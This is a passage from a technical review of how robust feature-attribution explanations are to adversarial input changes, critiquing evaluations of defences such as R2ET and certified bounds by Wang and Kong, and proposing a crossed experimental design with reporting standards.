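The class scores (logits) of a ReLU network have zero second derivatives except at kinks, so an attack that tries to change their gradients has no direction to follow. The attack may therefore return the original image, which gives a perfect overlap with the original explanation, even if crossing a nearby kink would change the explanation completely.

One remedy is to search on a copy of the network that uses softplus activations. The result depends on how sharply the softplus curve bends, so researchers should try several levels of sharpness.

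The other remedy is to explain the logarithm of the class probability. For class 1, with logits z and probabilities p, its gradient is:

∇ log p₁ = Σ pⱼ(∇z₁ − ∇zⱼ), summed over the other classes j

The gradient of a class's log-probability varies with the input because the probabilities do. Suppose a model has two features and three classes, with logits x₁ + x₂, x₂ and x₁. The gradient of the first logit is (1, 1) everywhere, so no attack can change it. The gradient of log p₁ is (p₂, p₃). At the input (2.10, 2.33), the probabilities are 82%, 10% and 8%, so feature 1 ranks first. At (2.33, 2.10), the last two probabilities swap and feature 2 ranks first, although class 1 still has 82%.

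With only two classes, the sum has a single term, p₂(∇z₁ − ∇z₂). Between kinks, this term can change in length but not in direction, so a search for a new ranking stalls again. The gradient of the probability has the same limitation. This may have affected R2ET's tests on tabular data, which used two classes and undefended ReLU networks, unless the search used a smooth copy of each network. If so, the undefended models would look more robust than they are, and the measured gains from defences such as Softplus would be too small.

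Explaining log-probabilities also changes the question from what raises a class's score to what raises it relative to the other classes, so results for logits and log-probabilities aren't interchangeable. With either remedy, researchers should report how often the search improved its objective at all.

### Stable explanations from a broken model

The ResNet-50 with zero sensitivity and 10% accuracy is easy to recognise as a failure once its accuracy appears next to its robustness. A partial failure is harder to see, especially if the paper reports only AUC. AUC depends on the ranking of the predictions, so a model that gives positive cases 0.51 and negative cases 0.49 gets the same perfect AUC as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

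Something like this may have happened with fast adversarial training on COMPAS. Removing the top features changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.37 for the undefended model and 0.10 for the defended one. Keeping only the top features changed it by 0.14 and 0.07, respectively. The defended model's explanations are therefore less faithful by the first test but more faithful by the second. A model whose output barely responds to any feature would produce both results. Reporting the loss and the spread of the predicted probabilities would help reveal such a model.

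Comparing each model with a trivial one also helps. On Bank, the R2ET variant with all pairs and no Hessian term reached a perfect overlap, but the undefended model's AUC was only 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A stable explanation of such weak predictions has limited value.

### Stable explanations that are wrong

A defence can keep accuracy high and still produce an explanation that has little to do with the model. Baniecki and Biecek credit Adebayo and colleagues with randomisation tests for this problem, which showed that judging explanations by eye can favour methods that merely look convincing. In one version, the researcher replaces the trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the explanation, which should change a great deal if it depends on what the network learned. A defended model should therefore have a high top-k overlap under attack and an overlap close to chance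 after randomisation. A constant heat map would fail the randomisation test because its overlap stays high in both cases.

Tests that remove features are more direct, but their results depend on what replaces the removed values. In *AIM*, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) compared three replacements on images, sound recordings and EEG recordings of brain activity: zeros, values interpolated from neighbouring features, and values from an adversarially altered copy of the input. They replaced the most important features in one copy of each input and the least important in another. The score is the difference in the model's accuracy between the two copies, divided by the drop in accuracy from replacing every feature, and averaged over different numbers of replaced features.

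Suppose accuracy is 90% on the original inputs, 10% with everything replaced, 40% without the most important features, and 80% without the least important ones. The score is then (80 − 40)/(90 − 10), or 0.5.

They tested six kinds of features, such as image regions and sound waveforms. In all six, the most faithful explanation method when features were replaced with adversarial values was different from the most faithful method with zeros or with interpolation. Zeros and interpolation gave the same top method in four of the six. A claim that a defence preserved faithfulness may therefore hold for one type of replacement and fail for another.

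Hsieh and colleagues suggest scoring a random ranking of the features as a control. The score should be close to zero, and a higher one means the replacement values are distorting the test. Adversarial values generally gave scores closest to zero. However, they are less suitable for comparing defences, because an adversarially trained network is meant to resist them. Replacing every feature may then hardly lower the network's accuracy, and dividing by such a small drop makes the score unreliable.

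### Selecting and tuning models

For each method in the R2ET experiments, Chen, Guo and colleagues excluded models whose AUC on the validation data was below a minimum, then chose the one with the highest top-k overlap on those data. Under this rule, a defence can gain overlap by losing prediction quality, as long as its AUC stays at or above the minimum. Plotting AUC against overlap for every model would show how much AUC was lost for each gain in overlap. It would also reveal cases like the R2ET model on ADHD, whose AUC fell below the stated minimum.

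Tuning gives a further advantage to methods with more versions to choose from. The researchers tried five settings for Softplus and five for weight decay. R2ET had four variants, with six candidate strengths for a penalty. Even if four variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about one standard deviation above the mean.

The R2ET paper gives some evidence of how large these chance differences are. It reports top-50 overlap for the ranking attack twice, once in the main results and once in a comparison of different values of k. The two figures for the same method and dataset differ by up to 2.4 points on ADHD and 0.8 points on MNIST. R2ET's lead on MNIST in the main results is 0.5 points. On BP, the best method differs between the two tables. The Hessian penalty scores 75.0% in one table, against 73.8% for the version of R2ET that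 uses the closest pairs, but 74.3% against 75.1% in the other.

Mehrpanah and colleagues took more care to treat the methods alike, but their choices also affect the result. They tuned one extra setting for each rival defence but kept the learning rate fixed at a low value, so they did not test any rival at the high learning rate that defines their own method. They stopped training when the training loss reached a set level, so that every model would fit the training data about equally well. Sensitivity changes during training, so a different stopping point could have changed the gaps between methods. The comparison would be fairer if every method had the same number of trials, including trials of different learning rates.

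The number of test inputs also limits precision. An accuracy of 87% has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points on Flower's 136 test images, but it would be 1.1 points on 1,000 images. Testing on more images wouldn't measure how much the result would change if the researchers retrained the network. To measure that, they would need to train it with several random seeds.

### Changing the architecture and the data together

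R2ET's tests cover tables, images and graphs, but much more than the data type changes between them:

| Setting | Tables | CIFAR-10 | Brain graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Two-layer | ResNet-18 | Siamese graph network |
| Explanation | Size of the gradient | Size of the gradient, summed over colours | Gradient times input |
| k | 8 | 50 | 50 |
| Maximum passes through the training data | 300 | 10, starting from the undefended model | 10 |
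| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Maximum attack steps | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

If a defence works on the graphs but fails on the tables, any of these differences could be the reason. Testing more datasets of the same kinds wouldn't show which one if each data type still had its own network and settings.

Suppose a defence gains 20 points on images and 15 on tables with a multilayer network, and 10 points on images and 5 on tables with a transformer. The multilayer network gains 10 points more on either data type. A researcher who tests only the multilayer network on tables and the transformer on images would see gains of 15 and 10 points, and put the difference between the networks at 5. Testing both networks on both data types would reveal the true difference.

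Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a transformer on each of three image collections. On ImageNette, the high learning rate lowered the plain gradient's sensitivity by 0.47 more for the convolutional network than for the transformer, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered it by 0.03 less. The effect of architecture therefore varied between image collections. They also used smaller networks for the smaller images, so the reversal could come from network size as well as from the data.

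### Bounds that don't depend on an attack

An attack gives only a lower limit on the worst case, while a certified bound gives an upper limit that holds for any attack within the budget.

Wang and Kong calculate their 2023 bound in three steps:

1. Replace ReLU with softplus.
2. Compute H, the matrix of derivatives of the attribution with respect to the input, and find its largest singular value.
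3. Multiply that value by ε, the longest change the attacker can make.

In the earlier example of x₁ × x₂, the largest singular value is 1, so a move of length 0.071 can change the gradient by at most 0.071, and the actual change equals that bound. Dividing the bound by the original gradient's length, 1.45, gives the sine of the largest possible angle between the two gradients, which is 2.8 degrees. That small turn still reverses the ranking of the two features, so a tight bound on cosine similarity doesn't guarantee a stable ranking.

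If the budget limits each feature separately, the bound is instead:

ε × √(sum of the absolute entries of HHᵀ)

Requiring the predicted class to stay the same doesn't lower the bound for changes of limited length. Reversing the worst change does just as much damage, and to first order, at least one of the two changes doesn't let the runner-up class overtake the predicted one.

The calculation assumes that the attribution changes linearly near the input. This is only approximately true, so some attacked explanations fell outside the bound. Wang and Kong corrected the bound by measuring how much the explanation changed in the worst direction and raising the bound where necessary. The table shows results for Integrated Gradients, with input changes of length 0.05 on the first two datasets and 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

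| Dataset | Training | Average change under attack | Average corrected bound | Outside the original bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 0.069 | 0.160 | 2.25% |
| MNIST | ART | 0.063 | 0.370 | 6.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial training | 0.066 | 0.087 | 2.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 0.039 | 0.253 | 0.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | IG-NORM | 0.015 | 0.162 | 0.42% |

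The bound is 1.3 times the measured change in the best of these cases and 11 times in the worst. A large gap could mean a loose bound or a weak attack. The researchers attacked each image 20 times and averaged the changes instead of keeping the largest, which widens the gap. They also report that the bound for one image can be within 0.0001 of the measured change, but this is the smallest gap in the test and is weak evidence of the gap for a typical image.

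On MNIST, ART looks slightly more robust than adversarial training when measured by the attack, but much less robust when measured by the bound. If the corrected bounds hold, the worst case is between 0.063 and 0.370 for ART and between 0.069 and 0.160 for adversarial training. These ranges overlap, so the experiment doesn't show which method is more robust.

All the corrected bounds held in the tests, but the correction checks only one direction and isn't a proof. In *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), Wang and Kong call the earlier method approximate and say it becomes intractable for larger images.

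### Later certificates

The 2024 paper drops the linearity assumption by averaging the attribution over random points in a ball around the input. If the input moves slightly, the old and new balls still overlap, and only the parts outside the overlap can change the average. With h for the averaged attribution, M for the greatest length an attribution can have, and V for the volume outside the overlap divided by the volume of one ball, the guarantee is:

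cosine similarity ≥ ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + M²V²)

The method works with any network whose attributions have a known maximum length, but it needs a lot of noise. When half of each ball lies in the overlap, V is 1. Since M can't be smaller than ‖h‖, the guaranteed similarity is then at most 0.71. On CIFAR-10, even that much overlap requires a ball whose radius is about 41 times the length of the attacker's change, because the overlap shrinks quickly as the number of input values grows.

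A worst-case guarantee doesn't ensure a better result under a particular attack. For example, smoothing raised the top-k overlap of Integrated Gradients from 47.4% to 53.0% for an undefended model, but lowered it from 70.8% to 67.3% for a model trained with IG-NORM.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels. They compute the explanation for many noisy copies of an image and mark each pixel as important if it is in the top K% and unimportant otherwise. If a pixel gets the same mark with a probability above a threshold τ, the method certifies it, and otherwise it abstains. The mark then holds for every input change shorter than:

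R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.9, R is 0.32. The method estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. The guarantee applies to the smoothed map of marks, not to the original scores.

The share of certified pixels can mislead if K is far from 50. If an explanation ranks the pixels at random for every noisy copy, then with K = 50 each pixel is important half the time, and the certification method abstains everywhere. With K = 90 and τ = 0.75, each pixel is in the top 90% often enough that the method certifies every pixel as important. Anani and colleagues also measure whether the certified pixels lie in the right part of the image and whether deleting them lowers the model's confidence. They tested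 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet networks, including a vision transformer. The best balance came from layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

An early certificate for explanations came from Levine and colleagues, who in 2019 guaranteed a minimum top-k overlap for a version of SmoothGrad. Liu and colleagues tightened that guarantee in 2022 and extended it to other ways of measuring the input change. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) object that existing certificates need heavily smoothed classifiers and are often too conservative. They propose a probabilistic guarantee, called soft stability, that works with any attribution method. In their tests on images and text, mild smoothing gave a better balance between accuracy and stability. However,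 a probabilistic guarantee still allows rare failures, which an attacker would look for.

### A design for a new comparison

A crossed experiment trains every combination of architecture, data type and training method. For example, a multilayer network and a transformer can both handle images, text and tables if the researchers divide the images into patches and convert words and columns into lists of numbers. Four training methods could be ordinary training, adversarial training, a Hessian penalty and a high learning rate. With five random seeds for each combination, the experiment needs:

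2 architectures × 3 data types × 4 training methods × 5 seeds = 120 runs

Tuning adds 144 runs if it tests six settings for each of the 24 combinations with one seed per setting. The undefended models should get the same six trials as the others.

With only one dataset per data type, a difference between the image and table results could come from the particular datasets rather than the data types. Adding a second dataset of each type would double the main experiment to 240 runs. Graphs would need a separate crossed experiment, using architectures that can process them.

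Five seeds are enough to detect large gains but not small leads. If the gain varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average over five seeds extends about 2.5 points either way. Detecting a lead of half a point, like R2ET's on MNIST and ROCT, would take far more runs.

The budgets also need a common basis, since pixel changes and word changes have no shared unit. One option is to give every model for a data type the same budget, set at the level where an attack on the prediction changes 10% of the undefended models' labels, averaged over both architectures. Results at half and twice that budget would show whether the conclusions depend on this choice.

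For each run, the researchers should report:

- clean accuracy, loss and the spread of the predicted probabilities
- top-k overlap, corrected for chance, and cosine similarity under each attack, along with the lowest values for each input
- the share of inputs on which each attack improved its objective, and the share on which it could keep the predicted class
- the same two metrics under random noise
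- a certified bound, where one exists, with the share of abstentions
- faithfulness with at least two kinds of replacement values, next to the score of a random ranking
- top-k overlap after randomising the weights
- the settings tried, the settings chosen and the training time

Publishing all 120 sets of results, including runs that failed to train, would let readers set their own minimum accuracy and see whether the ranking of the defences changes.
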